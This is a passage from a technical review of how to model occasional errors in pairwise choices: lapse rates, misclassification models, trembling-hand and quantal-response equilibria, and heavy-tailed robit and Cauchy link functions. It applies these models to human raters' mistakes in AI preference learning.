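
Wichmann and Hill were more wary of fixing the lapse rate at a constant. In their simulations, this gave unbiased results only when the constant was within about 0.01 of the true rate, and they had seen estimates from 0 to 0.05 for a single observer. A rough constant still prevents one wrong button press from badly distorting the fit, but it leaves a smaller bias that matters more as the data accumulate.

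If the constant is too high, the model overestimates gaps. The 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed for their raters implies that people get even the most obvious comparison wrong 5% of the time. Suppose the true lapse rate is 2%. The model would then estimate a gap of 2 as about 2.4, because it attributes some of the ordinary errors to lapses. Raters would get a pair with a gap of 4 wrong only 2.8% of the time. The model cannot predict an error rate that low at any gap, so its estimate would grow towards infinity if nothing else constrained the values.

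The rate can also be estimated from the data within set limits, which vary with the participants. *A model of audio–visual motion integration during active self-movement* caps the rate at 0.02. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows rates up to 0.1, partly because elderly people and neurological patients may lose attention more often. When the data provide little information about the rate, the estimate can end up at one of the limits, in which case the researcher has in effect fixed the rate unintentionally.

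A Bayesian prior gives more weight to more plausible rates instead of imposing a hard limit. Schütt and colleagues use a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10 for the ceiling error because it gave relatively unbiased estimates of threshold and width over a large range of simulated rates. This prior has a mean of about 9% and carries as much weight as nine easy trials answered correctly. Although it peaks at zero, it puts 54% of its probability above Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06.

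Answers to easy questions quickly outweigh this prior. After two errors on 100 easy questions, the mean estimate falls from 9% to 2.7%. Without easy questions, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. In the Palamedes example, which used the same prior, 3,000 trials narrowed the range of plausible rates only slightly. Palamedes Toolbox recommends different priors for animals, young children, experienced observers and undergraduates who take part for course credit.

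Researchers can also estimate the lapse rate from several conditions together. Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* describes a default in which each experimental condition has its own threshold and slope but all conditions share one lapse rate. The justification is that lapses, by definition, don't depend on the stimulus. Researchers can then use easy questions in one condition to estimate the lapse rate for another that has none.

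Sharing a rate across people is harder to defend, because a few people accounted for many of the failures in the attention checks in the previous section. In the hypothetical group described there, whose average error rate is 4.4%, a single shared rate would make the careful people look almost nine times as error-prone as they are, and the careless ones less than a quarter as error-prone. A hierarchical model compromises by giving each person a separate rate but assuming that all the rates come from a common distribution. The estimate for someone who answered only a few questions is therefore pulled towards the rates of the rest of the group.

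The choice of method doesn't always matter. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* reports an initial analysis without lapses and a second fit to the same data with a separate lapse rate for each participant. Adding lapses slightly changed the estimates of how precisely people judged distance, but the differences between conditions stayed the same. Lapses that are equally common in every condition may distort all the estimates in much the same way and leave comparisons between them intact. Preference learning is less protected because it compares close pairs with obvious ones, and lapses affect the two very differently.

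For a preference model, the most defensible approach is probably to measure the lapse rate on obvious pairs, use that measurement as a prior, and let the rate vary between people if each has answered enough questions. If there are no obvious pairs, a small constant is a reasonable substitute. Estimating the rate freely from close comparisons is the weakest option.

### Misrecorded answers in econometrics

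Statisticians and economists reached much the same model by starting from wrong answers in survey records. In 1988, Copas proposed a simple model for yes-or-no data in which a few responses have been misrecorded, along with methods for robust estimation and for diagnosing problems. He also warned that the alternative, outlier-resistant fitting, gives coefficients larger in magnitude than maximum likelihood does, so they need to be shrunk. Some surprising answers are genuine, and giving them less weight makes people look more consistent than they are.

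Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, developed the version that economists use. It has two error probabilities. The first, α₀, is the chance that a true "no" appears in the data as "yes", and the second, α₁, is the chance that a true "yes" appears as "no". If F is the probability that the true answer is "yes", then

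P(recorded "yes") = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × F.

This is the psychometric function in different notation, with α₀ as the guess rate and α₁ as the lapse rate. To estimate it, the analyst replaces F with this probability in the log-likelihood, which adds the log of the probability for every recorded "yes" and the log of one minus the probability for every recorded "no". The analyst then finds the coefficients and the two error probabilities that together maximize this sum. If both error probabilities are zero, the model reduces to ordinary logit or probit (the version with a normal curve), so the analyst can also use the estimates to test whether misclassification is a problem.

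Two probabilities are useful for preference data because people who aren't looking may favour one side of the screen. Suppose a rater lapses on 4% of comparisons and clicks the left-hand answer in three-quarters of those lapses. The chance of recording "left" when the rater prefers the right-hand answer is then 3%, and the chance of the opposite error is 1%. The two always add up to the lapse rate. If the rater is equally likely to click either side during a lapse, both equal ε/2 and the model reduces to the formula for preferences.

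The method requires α₀ and α₁ to sum to less than one. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this a relatively weak condition, since it fails only when errors are so common that the record no longer indicates, on average, which answer was true. Without it, a model in which raters prefer accurate answers and 5% of the labels are reversed would fit the data exactly as well as one in which they prefer inaccurate answers and 95% are reversed. The condition rules out the second model. If the sum is exactly one, the recorded answers carry no information about F.

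Random lapses cannot push the sum above one, because a lapse rate cannot exceed 100%. But the sum can exceed one if most raters misread the instruction as "pick the worse answer", and the model would then learn the reverse of the raters' preferences with high confidence.

Hausman reports that misclassifying as little as 2% of the answers caused significant bias in simulations, even in large samples. The direct effect of misclassification is much milder. According to *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, when the errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, a variable's observed effect on the probability of a "yes" is smaller than its true effect by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error probabilities. With 2% of answers reversed in each direction, the observed effect is 96% of the true one. The larger bias arises when an analyst fits a curve that runs from 0 to 1 to such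 data, as in Wichmann and Hill's example of the blink.

Hausman and his co-authors applied the method to records of job changes from the US Current Population Survey. They estimated that 6% of people who had stayed in their jobs were recorded as having changed them, and that 31% of those who had changed jobs were recorded as having stayed. Allowing for these errors changed many of the model's other coefficients by large amounts. A preference model with a single flip rate could not have represented the difference between the two error rates.

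These estimates depend on the assumed shape of F, because the model treats any errors that F doesn't predict as misclassification. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and never lapse, but an analyst fits the normal curve of Thurstone's model instead. If the two curves agree at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 5 the normal curve predicts errors on 0.1% of choices, while the actual rate is 0.67%. The analyst would probably attribute the difference to a lapse rate of around 1%. Hausman and his co-authors checked for this by re-estimating the error rates without assuming a particular curve, and got similar figures for the job data. That check needs observations for which the true answer is almost certain, because without a formula for F, the error rates can be estimated only from the levels at which the curve flattens.

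## What is a trembling hand, and how do economists use it?

A constant tremble is a fixed small chance of choosing an unintended option. In a statistical model of choice data, it is the same as a lapse rate. The idea comes from game theory, where the economist Reinhard Selten used it to decide which solutions of a game make sense, not to describe how often people make mistakes.

### Mistakes as a test of equilibria

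A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing plan while the others keep to theirs. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the owner of a town's only shop plans to start a ruinous price war if a rival opens. If a potential rival expects this and stays away, neither can gain by changing plan. The rival would lose money by opening, and the owner's plan costs nothing because the price war never happens. Yet if the rival did open, the owner would do better to share the market than to fight.

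Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, wanted a definition of equilibrium that properly handled situations like this, which the players' plans prevent from arising. He supposed that at every decision a player may pick any available action by accident. If the newcomer sometimes opens by mistake, whether 1% of the time or once in a million times, the plan to fight costs the owner money on those occasions, so a plan to share the market is better. Selten then let the probability of mistakes shrink to zero and kept only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria with mistakes. These are called trembling-hand perfect equilibria, and they exclude the price war.

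Van Damme's survey *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (1991) quotes Selten's explanation. Selten wrote that absolutely rational players would make no mistakes, but he proposed to treat complete rationality as "a limiting case of incomplete rationality". He did not specify the psychological mechanism that picks the action when a player errs, except that it gives every action some chance. He also assumed that mistakes at different decisions are independent, and van Damme notes that other game theorists have criticized this assumption. None of this requires an estimate of how often real people err, and because the probability of a tremble goes to zero in the limit, the resulting equilibrium may contain no errors.

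### Are costly mistakes rarer?

Selten's trembles may depend on what a mistake costs, but they don't have to. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, thought that they should. The game below, which also appears in the lecture notes of Dán (2025), *Computational Game Theory*, shows why it matters. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff:

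| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **You choose B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **You choose C** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The game's Nash equilibria include both players choosing A, both choosing B, and both choosing C. A player who expects the other to choose C gets −7 from either B or C, so has no reason to switch from C.

Now suppose that each player picks each unintended action 1% of the time. If the other player intends to choose C, B has an average payoff of −6.86 and C has one of −7.02, so a player would switch to B. This holds for any tremble, because B is never worse than C and is better whenever the other player actually plays A or B. "Both C" is therefore not trembling-hand perfect.

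"Both B" is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If the other player intends B and trembles to A and C equally often, B yields an average of −0.07 and A yields −0.08. B is slightly better because an accidental C results in −9 for a player who chose A and −7 for one who chose B. A would be better only if accidental As were more than twice as common as accidental Cs. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern of vanishing trembles support the equilibrium, and equal trembles do.

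Equal trembles look odd here, though, because against someone who chooses B, an accidental A loses nothing and an accidental C loses 7. Myerson argued that players try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes and so make them much less often. In his proper equilibrium, whenever one action is a worse response than another, its probability can be at most a small fraction of the other's, and that fraction goes to zero. If the fraction is 1% and accidental As happen 1% of the time, accidental Cs happen at most 0.01% of the time. The expected payoff is then about 0.009 for A and −0.001 for B, so both players would switch to A. "Both A" is the only proper equilibrium of the three.

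Myerson's condition uses only the ranking of the actions, so a mistake must be rarer than a less costly one by the same factor whether it costs a penny more or a fortune more. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) makes the more basic objection that the usual account does not justify its central idea, that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which the probability of an error does depend on how much payoff it loses. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they take into account that others do the same. The logit version of quantal response equilibrium is the Boltzmann model with expected payoffs as the values. Those payoffs depend on the other players' error rates, so an equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when each player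 responds to it.

Take β = 1 in the same game. The equilibrium has both players choosing A 65.9% of the time, B 34.1% and C 0.008%. Against such an opponent, A pays about 0.66 on average, B about 0 and C about −8.3. The ratio of A to B should then be exp(0.66), or about 1.9, and 65.9 divided by 34.1 is indeed 1.9. Other values of β give these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
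| 0.1 | 39.4% | 39.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 34.1% | 0.008% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 10⁻¹⁸% |

As β grows, play converges on "both A", which is also the proper equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey meant the errors to be part of the prediction, so they did not need to take the limit. They fitted the model by maximum likelihood to data from a variety of experiments.

One reason to want such a model is that a fairly modest chance of error by one player can change the other's best choice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a game in which player 1 can take $4 and leave player 2 with $1, or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 can take $8 and leave player 1 with $2, or pass in turn, and so on for a known number of rounds. In every Nash equilibrium player 1 takes the money at once, yet fewer than 10% of people in laboratory experiments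 do. If player 1 could take $16 in the third round, passing in the first would be worthwhile as soon as player 2 had more than a one-in-seven chance of passing by mistake.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) objected that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the analyst may choose any distribution for the errors. Goeree and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that applied work assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action. With two actions, that assumption alone implies that players choose the better one at least half the time. The exponential tail comes from the logit version, not from this assumption.

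Myerson's argument about effort is perhaps the best defence of that tail, but it applies to people who know how much a mistake would hurt them and can do something to prevent it. A wrong click usually has no consequences for raters, so the argument hardly applies to them, and the tail might not describe their errors.

### From games to lotteries

Experimental economists needed a model of error for a more practical reason. They often ask people to choose between lotteries, and the theories they test typically predict one definite choice from each person. But people contradict themselves, sometimes when they answer the same question twice. Without an allowance for error, a single stray answer would refute all of these theories.

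Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people have a definite preference in each pair of options and report the opposite at a constant rate. One well-known choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Another is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, which is the first choice with every probability divided by four. Under expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, anyone who prefers the safer option in one pair must prefer it in the other.

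Suppose the error rate is 10%. Someone who prefers the safer option both times will choose it both times 81% of the time, and will choose the riskier option both times 1% of the time. They will answer "safer, then riskier" 9% of the time and "riskier, then safer" 9% of the time. Someone who prefers the riskier option both times will also give each of these mixed answers 9% of the time. So if expected utility theory is right, the two mixed patterns should be equally common, whatever mixture of people took part. If 40 people in 100 chose "safer, then riskier" and only 5 chose the reverse, no constant error rate could explain the difference.

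Earlier tests mostly counted how many answers fitted a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Harless and Camerer used maximum likelihood to account for both, which also let them combine 23 data sets with several thousand choices. A theory that allows more patterns will always fit better, so they ended with a menu of theories. It included expected utility theory, the simpler rule of maximizing expected winnings, and two more flexible theories, prospect theory and "mixed fanning", in which attitudes to risk shift with the quality of the lotteries on offer. Expected utility fitted poorly when the two lotteries in a pair had different possible prizes, and better when the possible prizes were the same.

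Their error rate is a flip rate, since each error reverses a preference. Other economists define a tremble as a choice made completely at random, so their tremble rate is a lapse rate.

A constant error rate is convenient but plainly wrong for close choices. *The gradual nature of economic errors* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2022) studied decisions with an objectively correct answer that did not depend on attitudes to risk. People made more errors, and took longer, as the expected values of the options got closer. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2024) also points to evidence that errors depend on how strongly people prefer one option. A tremble alone cannot produce this pattern. It is more plausible as an addition to a model in which errors already become rarer as the gap between the options grows.

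Researchers can test whether a model needs a tremble. In *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, Moffatt and Peters (2001) applied the three classical statistical tests to the restriction that the tremble is zero. The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the model fits with and without a tremble. The Wald test checks whether the estimated tremble is far from zero relative to its standard error. The Lagrange multiplier test uses only the model without a tremble and checks whether the fit would improve if the tremble rose slightly above zero. They also extended the approach to experiments in which each person makes many choices.

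The probability of a tremble can't be negative, which lowers the threshold for the likelihood-ratio test. If nobody trembles, the estimated probability will be exactly zero in about half of large samples, and in those samples adding trembles to the model won't improve the fit. The test statistic therefore has to exceed only about 2.7 at the 5% level, instead of the usual 3.8. An analyst who uses the usual threshold will miss some real trembles.

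### Choosing the lottery that is worse in every respect

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared the tremble with its two main rivals. They used two samples of 46 people. Each person chose between two lotteries 90 times, giving 8,280 choices in all.

One rival is the Fechner model, in which a person has stable preferences but perceives the difference in value between two lotteries with random noise. The Boltzmann model for two options is a Fechner model with logistic noise. The other rival is the random preference model, in which the person's taste for risk varies from one choice to the next, but the person always picks the lottery that best suits their taste at that moment. Economists can add a tremble to either model.

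The models differ most sharply on pairs in which one lottery is worse in every respect. Suppose people choose between a 30% and a 25% chance of winning £20, and win nothing otherwise. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the 30% chance, however much their taste for risk varies, so the random preference model gives the other choice a probability of zero. If even one person in a data set makes that choice, the model's likelihood is zero, however large the data set.

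The Fechner model has the opposite problem. If winning £20 is worth 10 noise units more than winning nothing, the 30% chance is worth only half a unit more than the 25% chance. These are the predictions for that case, with a tremble of 2% where there is one:

| Model | Share choosing the 25% chance |
|---|---|
| Random preference | 0% |
| Random preference with tremble | 1% |
| Fechner | 37.8% |
| Fechner with tremble | 38.0% |

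Hardly anyone who has read the question would choose the 25% chance, since the comparison is easy even though little is at stake. People still choose it occasionally, and a tremble allows for that. Adding a tremble to the Fechner model doesn't help here, because the model already predicts too many errors and a tremble can only add more.

The best-fitting model in the comparison by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden combined random preferences with a tremble. It also used rank-dependent theory, a relative of expected utility in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The good fit of random preferences with a tremble is good evidence for a small rate of error unrelated to taste. It is weaker evidence against value-dependent noise in general, because a Fechner model could avoid most of its false predictions if the noise were smaller for lotteries that are easy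 to compare.

The same issue can arise when people rate AI outputs. Two answers might be identical except that one has a misspelt word. The difference in value is small, but a careful rater will nearly always choose the correctly spelt answer. The Boltzmann model can account for this only by treating the spelling error as a serious fault.

A dominated choice is also good evidence of a tremble only when the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) offered students a lottery with a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. The alternative had an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. The first is better because its chance of paying at least any given amount is never lower and sometimes higher, but about 70% of the students chose the second. Trembles can't explain that, since even people who choose at random are wrong only half the time.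 The students probably preferred the second lottery because two of its three prizes were large.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden also found that people trembled less often as they gained experience, and that their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. So a tremble rate that is constant across lotteries may still change over time. This is a reason not to measure a rater's error rate only on their first few comparisons, when it may be unusually high. But the finding doesn't show that the rate keeps falling beyond ninety choices, and some of Christiano and colleagues' contractors made several thousand comparisons. Over that many, boredom may well undo the benefit of practice.

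### Is a tremble just a name for what the model misses?

Trembles are now standard in experimental economics, and *Experimetrics* (Moffatt, 2020) includes them in its survey of the field's techniques. A fair criticism is that they have no psychological basis, since Selten left the mechanism unspecified. In a model of lottery choice, the tremble is a parameter that can absorb anything the rest of the model fails to explain. If the theory of risk is wrong, the estimated tremble will probably rise, and the economist may conclude that people were careless.

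The constant tremble has some basis in psychology. Norman's slips and the failures of attention in perception experiments are real causes of error, and neither depends much on the value of the options. A constant tremble also makes testable predictions. The rate should be about the same on easy pairs of very different value, and an estimate from one set of obvious choices should also fit another. A parameter that only compensated for a theory's faults would be unlikely to pass both tests.

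Some of the errors that economists now attribute to trembles may follow a pattern. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, presents a model in which people sometimes compare values imprecisely and sometimes follow a shortcut, such as a rule of thumb about probabilities. Like a tremble, a shortcut can produce a bad choice even when the gap in value is large, but it tends to produce the same bad choice every time. Repeating a question can therefore help distinguish the two. Someone who chooses at random 4% of the time will pick the worse of two options twice running in only about 4 cases in 10,000, while someone with a misleading rule of thumb will do it almost every time.

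## What changes if errors are heavy-tailed?

A heavy-tailed model allows for large mistakes without adding a tremble, because it assumes that extreme noise in how people perceive value is more common than the Boltzmann model implies.

### From the error distribution to the link function

As the first section explained, a chooser who perceives each option's value with some random error picks the worse option only when the errors favour it by more than the gap d. If F(d) is the probability that they favour it by less than d, then

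P(choosing the better option) = F(d).

The link function is therefore the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two errors, so any assumption about the errors determines a link function. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives this result in general form for Fechner models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers the two classic cases, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. In *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, Ali and Aslam (2020) discuss these alongside a 2009 model with Cauchy errors and add their own model with Student-t errors.

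The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped, and its degrees-of-freedom parameter, ν, sets how heavy its tails are. It is the Cauchy distribution when ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. When the gap is large, doubling it divides the error rate by about 2^ν, so errors halve under the Cauchy and fall to a quarter when ν = 2. Under the logistic curve, doubling the gap from 10 to 20 divides the error rate by about 22,000.

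The table compares four error distributions with a model that has logistic errors and a 10% lapse rate. Each of the four is scaled so that its curve is as steep at zero as the logistic curve. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

| Errors | Probability of choosing the better option | Wrong at d = 2 | Wrong at d = 5 | Wrong at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Φ(d/1.6) | 10.5% | 0.09% | 0.00000002% |
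| Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−d)) | 11.9% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1/2 + d/(2√(d² + 4)) | 14.6% | 3.6% | 0.97% |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(πd/4)/π | 18.0% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Logistic, 10% lapse rate | 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−d)) | 15.7% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The four matched curves hardly differ for close comparisons, with error rates between 26.5% and 28.8% at a gap of 1. But at a gap of 10, the Cauchy error rate is almost 900 times the logistic rate and not far below the lapse model's.

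### How hard one surprising choice pulls

The shape of the tail matters most when someone makes a choice that the model considers nearly impossible. If the fitted gap is d and the person chose the worse option, that choice contributes log F(−d) to the log-likelihood. Shrinking the gap makes the choice more probable, so the choice pulls the gap down. The strength of the pull is the slope of log F(−d), which equals f(d)/F(−d), where f is the density of the error. These are its values for the same five models:

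| Errors | Pull at d = 2 | Pull at d = 5 | Pull at d = 10 | As d grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | grows in proportion to d |
| Logistic | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.0 | approaches 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.19 | falls like 2/d |
| Cauchy | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 | falls like 1/d |
| Logistic, 10% lapse rate | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.0008 | falls like 18 exp(−d) |

An observation's influence is how far it can move an estimate. With normal errors, a choice's influence keeps growing as the choice becomes more surprising. With logistic errors, influence has an upper limit, but a misclick on an obvious pair still reaches it. An estimator is redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more surprising. The last three models in the table have this property with respect to the gap. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language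 model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model, and a variant called Hölder-DPO is designed to be redescending.

A reward model usually estimates weights on features rather than separate gaps, and the Cauchy offers less protection for weights. Suppose a reward model adds one noise unit for each correct fact in an answer, and a rater picks an answer with 20 fewer correct facts than its rival. The pull on the weight per fact is the pull on the gap multiplied by 20. Under the logistic curve, the pull on the weight is 20, and it would be 40 if the answers differed by 40 facts. Under the Cauchy, it is about 1 however large the difference, because the pull on the gap shrinks as 1/d. Only the lapse model reduces it to nearly zero.

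Redescending estimators discount choices that look surprising given the current estimates, which may be wrong. If training starts with two answers in the wrong order and 10 units apart, every correct label looks like a bizarre error. Each one pulls the estimates towards the truth with a strength of 1 under the logistic curve, 0.1 under the Cauchy and 0.0008 under the lapse model. An algorithm that climbs the likelihood in small steps could stay near the wrong estimates for a long time, and with many linked values it might settle at an inferior local maximum. Starting from ordinary Bradley–Terry estimates would probably reduce the risk.

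### Robit models

Replacing the normal errors in a probit model with Student-t errors gives a robit model. Liu proposed the two-outcome version in 2004 as a robust alternative to logistic and probit regression. Part of the model's appeal is that a Student-t error can also be written as a normal error with a random variance. *Robust Modeling Using Non-Elliptically Contoured Multivariate t Distributions* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) uses this form to build several such models. Each choice has its own positive random number q, which is a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom divided by ν, so it averages 1. Given q, the error is normal with variance 1/q, so it can be enormous when q is near zero.

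Robit therefore describes people whose noise is ordinary most of the time and occasionally very large. With ν = 2, about 1% of choices have a q below 0.01, which makes the typical error at least ten times its usual size. A lapse-rate model is the extreme case, where most choices have ordinary noise and the rest have infinite noise, which makes them coin tosses.

The same construction shows how robit discounts surprising choices. Nobody observes q or the error, so the estimation repeatedly draws a plausible error for each choice, draws a plausible q given that error, and refits the coefficients by a regression that weights each choice by its q. For two options, a choice with an error of z has an average weight of (ν + 1)/(ν + z²), where z is in units of the normal scale. With ν = 2, a choice with no error has a weight of 1.5 and a choice with an error of 10 has a weight of 0.03, so the second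 counts about a fiftieth as much.

Noise can also vary in ways an analyst could model directly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every prompt its own noise scale, because some questions are harder to judge than others. Ignoring this variation can produce a heavy tail even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. If half the prompts have a noise scale of 1 and half a scale of 5, raters choose an answer that is worse by 10 about 0.005% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second. An analyst who pools the prompts sees 6% and may conclude that raters are careless.

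### Evidence from travel choices

The most detailed comparison of robit with probit comes from transport research. In *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 choices among four options, with Student-t errors (ν = 2). They then raised one attribute of an option by 10% to calculate its elasticity, the percentage change in how often people choose the option for each 1% change in the attribute. The true elasticity was 1.68, the robit estimate was 1.70 and the probit estimate was 1.60.

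Robit should be more accurate here, because the simulation followed the robit model exactly. It may be more informative that probit's estimate was only about 5% too low, even though the errors were very heavy-tailed. In a second simulation, the comparisons with the base option had different tails (ν = 5, 3 and 1). One elasticity had a true value of 1.25. Ordinary robit, which assumes that all the tails are alike, estimated it at 1.22, and probit estimated it at 1.08. For another attribute, both models gave −0.70 when the true value was −0.65, and only a generalized robit with a separate ν for each comparison got it right.

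Krueger and colleagues then turned to real trips from the London Travel Demand Survey of 2012 to 2015. They fitted the models to 9,658 trips by 4,000 people, who had walked, cycled, driven or taken public transport, and tested the predictions on one trip each from 1,000 other people:

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood, fitted trips | Log-likelihood, new trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 23 | −8,295.6 | −962.0 |
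| Robit | 24 | −8,099.7 | −955.6 |
| Generalized robit | 26 | −8,090.0 | −954.3 |

In the data used for fitting, a gain of 196 points from one extra parameter is very strong evidence against normal errors. The gain for new trips was real but small, with robit raising the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to people's actual choices from 38.2% to 38.5%. Most trips are not surprising, so modeling the surprising ones better adds little to average accuracy.

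The estimated ν was 2.2 (95% interval 1.8 to 2.7), which is far from normal and close to the Student-t row in the tables above. In the generalized model, the estimates varied widely across comparisons with driving, from 18.5 for public transport (nearly normal) to 4.7 for walking and 1.2 for cycling (almost Cauchy).

Krueger and colleagues suspected that the data contained misreported and misclassified trips as well as behaviour the model could not explain. The cycling result seems to fit the last of these best. Only 3.5% of the trips were by bicycle, and some people cycle because they love it, whatever the journey time. If the model has no variable for this enthusiasm, it can only account for their trips with huge errors. When Krueger and colleagues let people's tastes vary, robit still fitted better than probit, but the tastes concerned time spent in vehicles and unpredictable traffic,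 so a hidden love of cycling would have remained in the error term. An analyst can infer from a low ν that surprising choices are common, but not whether they are mistakes.

Switching from probit to robit affected some conclusions more than others. When walking times fall by 10%, the estimated elasticity of walking is −1.57 under probit and −1.77 under robit. The estimated value of an hour saved outside a vehicle is £32.70 under probit and £37.03 under robit, with widely overlapping intervals. Heavy tails may matter less for estimates of how people trade one thing against another than for estimates of how strongly their choices respond.

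A year earlier, Dubey, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had introduced the first robit model for more than two options in *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel*. They argued that it estimates and predicts preferences better than probit when some options are rarely chosen, which fits the London result for cycling. They also let ν depend on people's characteristics, so that some groups could be less certain in their choices than others. In data on electric vehicles, their model gave lower elasticities than its normal counterpart and a higher willingness to pay for vehicle improvements. In London, however, the elasticity of walking was higher than under the normal model. So an analyst can't correct a probit estimate for heavy tails by always adjusting it in the same direction.

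Heavy-tailed models can also widen the gaps between items without changing their order. Ali and Aslam ranked four statistics journals by how often they cited each other, and got the same order for every value of ν. The fit was best with ν between 2 and 4. Of the citations between *Biometrika* and *Communications in Statistics*, 95.7% went to *Biometrika*. Calculated from that figure alone, the gap between the two journals is 3.1 under the logistic curve and 9.3 under the Cauchy curve with the same slope at zero. A reward model with a badly chosen link function could rank every answer correctly and still be wrong about how much better the best one is.

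### When "heavy-tailed" means exponential

Researchers use "heavy-tailed" in more than one sense. Krueger and colleagues apply it to the Laplace distribution, which Benoit and colleagues used in a choice model in 2016. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, but its tails are exponential, like those of the logistic. With the same slope at zero as the other curves, it gives an error rate of 0.34% at a gap of 10 and 0.002% at a gap of 20. The pull of a wrong choice stays at 0.5 however large the gap, so the model is not redescending. Benoit and colleagues found their estimates less sensitive to outliers than probit estimates, as expected, because the pull under probit grows without limit.

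The logistic curve has a heavier tail than the normal. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning walking robots and exoskeletons to people's preferences, found that the logistic curve worked better and credited its heavier tail. But the logistic is not heavy-tailed by the usual definition, which requires the tail to fall more slowly than any exponential. The Laplace distribution also fails to meet that definition, while the Student-t and Cauchy distributions meet it.

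### Telling a heavy tail from a constant error rate

Heavy-tailed models and lapse models make different predictions about obvious questions. If errors are heavy-tailed, people should make errors less often on a question with a gap of 20 than on one with a gap of 10. If errors are lapses, the error rate should be the same for both.

Both models can fit the ladder of eleven answers from the first section, the lapse model with a rate of 4% and the heavy-tailed model with Student-t errors and ν of about 1.4. They agree about neighbours and about the top and bottom answers, but disagree about the other pairs:

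| Distance between answers on the ladder | Wrong choices, 4% lapse rate | Wrong choices, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 27% | 27% |
| 5 steps | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 10 steps | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 steps (on a longer ladder) | 2.0% | 0.75% |

The difference between the models would reach twice its standard error after roughly 230 comparisons of answers five steps apart, or about 350 comparisons of answers 20 steps apart. These numbers are modest, but they assume that the spacing of the ladder is already known from comparisons of neighbouring answers.

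A more direct test is to compare error rates at two large gaps. If the errors are Cauchy, the rate falls from 4.0% at a gap of 10 to 2.0% at a gap of 20, and detecting the fall takes about 600 comparisons at each gap. With ν = 2, the rate falls from 0.97% to 0.25%, and detecting the fall takes about 900. Few preference data sets contain that many obvious pairs, since developers mostly want raters to judge answers that are hard to tell apart. The same shortage makes the lapse rate hard to estimate.

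When the data can't distinguish a constant lapse rate from heavy-tailed errors, the likely cause of the errors can help. Misclicks and distractions suggest a constant rate. Differences in how well raters know the subject, or in how hard the questions are, act like changes in the noise scale and should produce an error rate that keeps falling as the choice becomes more obvious. Raters of AI answers presumably make errors for both kinds of reasons. An analyst can add a lapse rate to a robit model, but with few obvious pairs, the lapse rate and ν would be hard to estimate separately because both would account for the same handful of errors.

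### Learning the noise distribution from the data

An analyst can also estimate the shape of the curve along with the values. Kallus (2025) does this for language models in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. One of his methods calculates the gap that the current language model implies for each pair of answers, sorts the pairs by that gap, and fits the curve that best matches the raters' choices. It then holds the curve fixed, improves the language model for a while, and repeats the process. The curve has to rise or stay level as the gap grows, but it can take any other shape, including one that flattens out at 98%.

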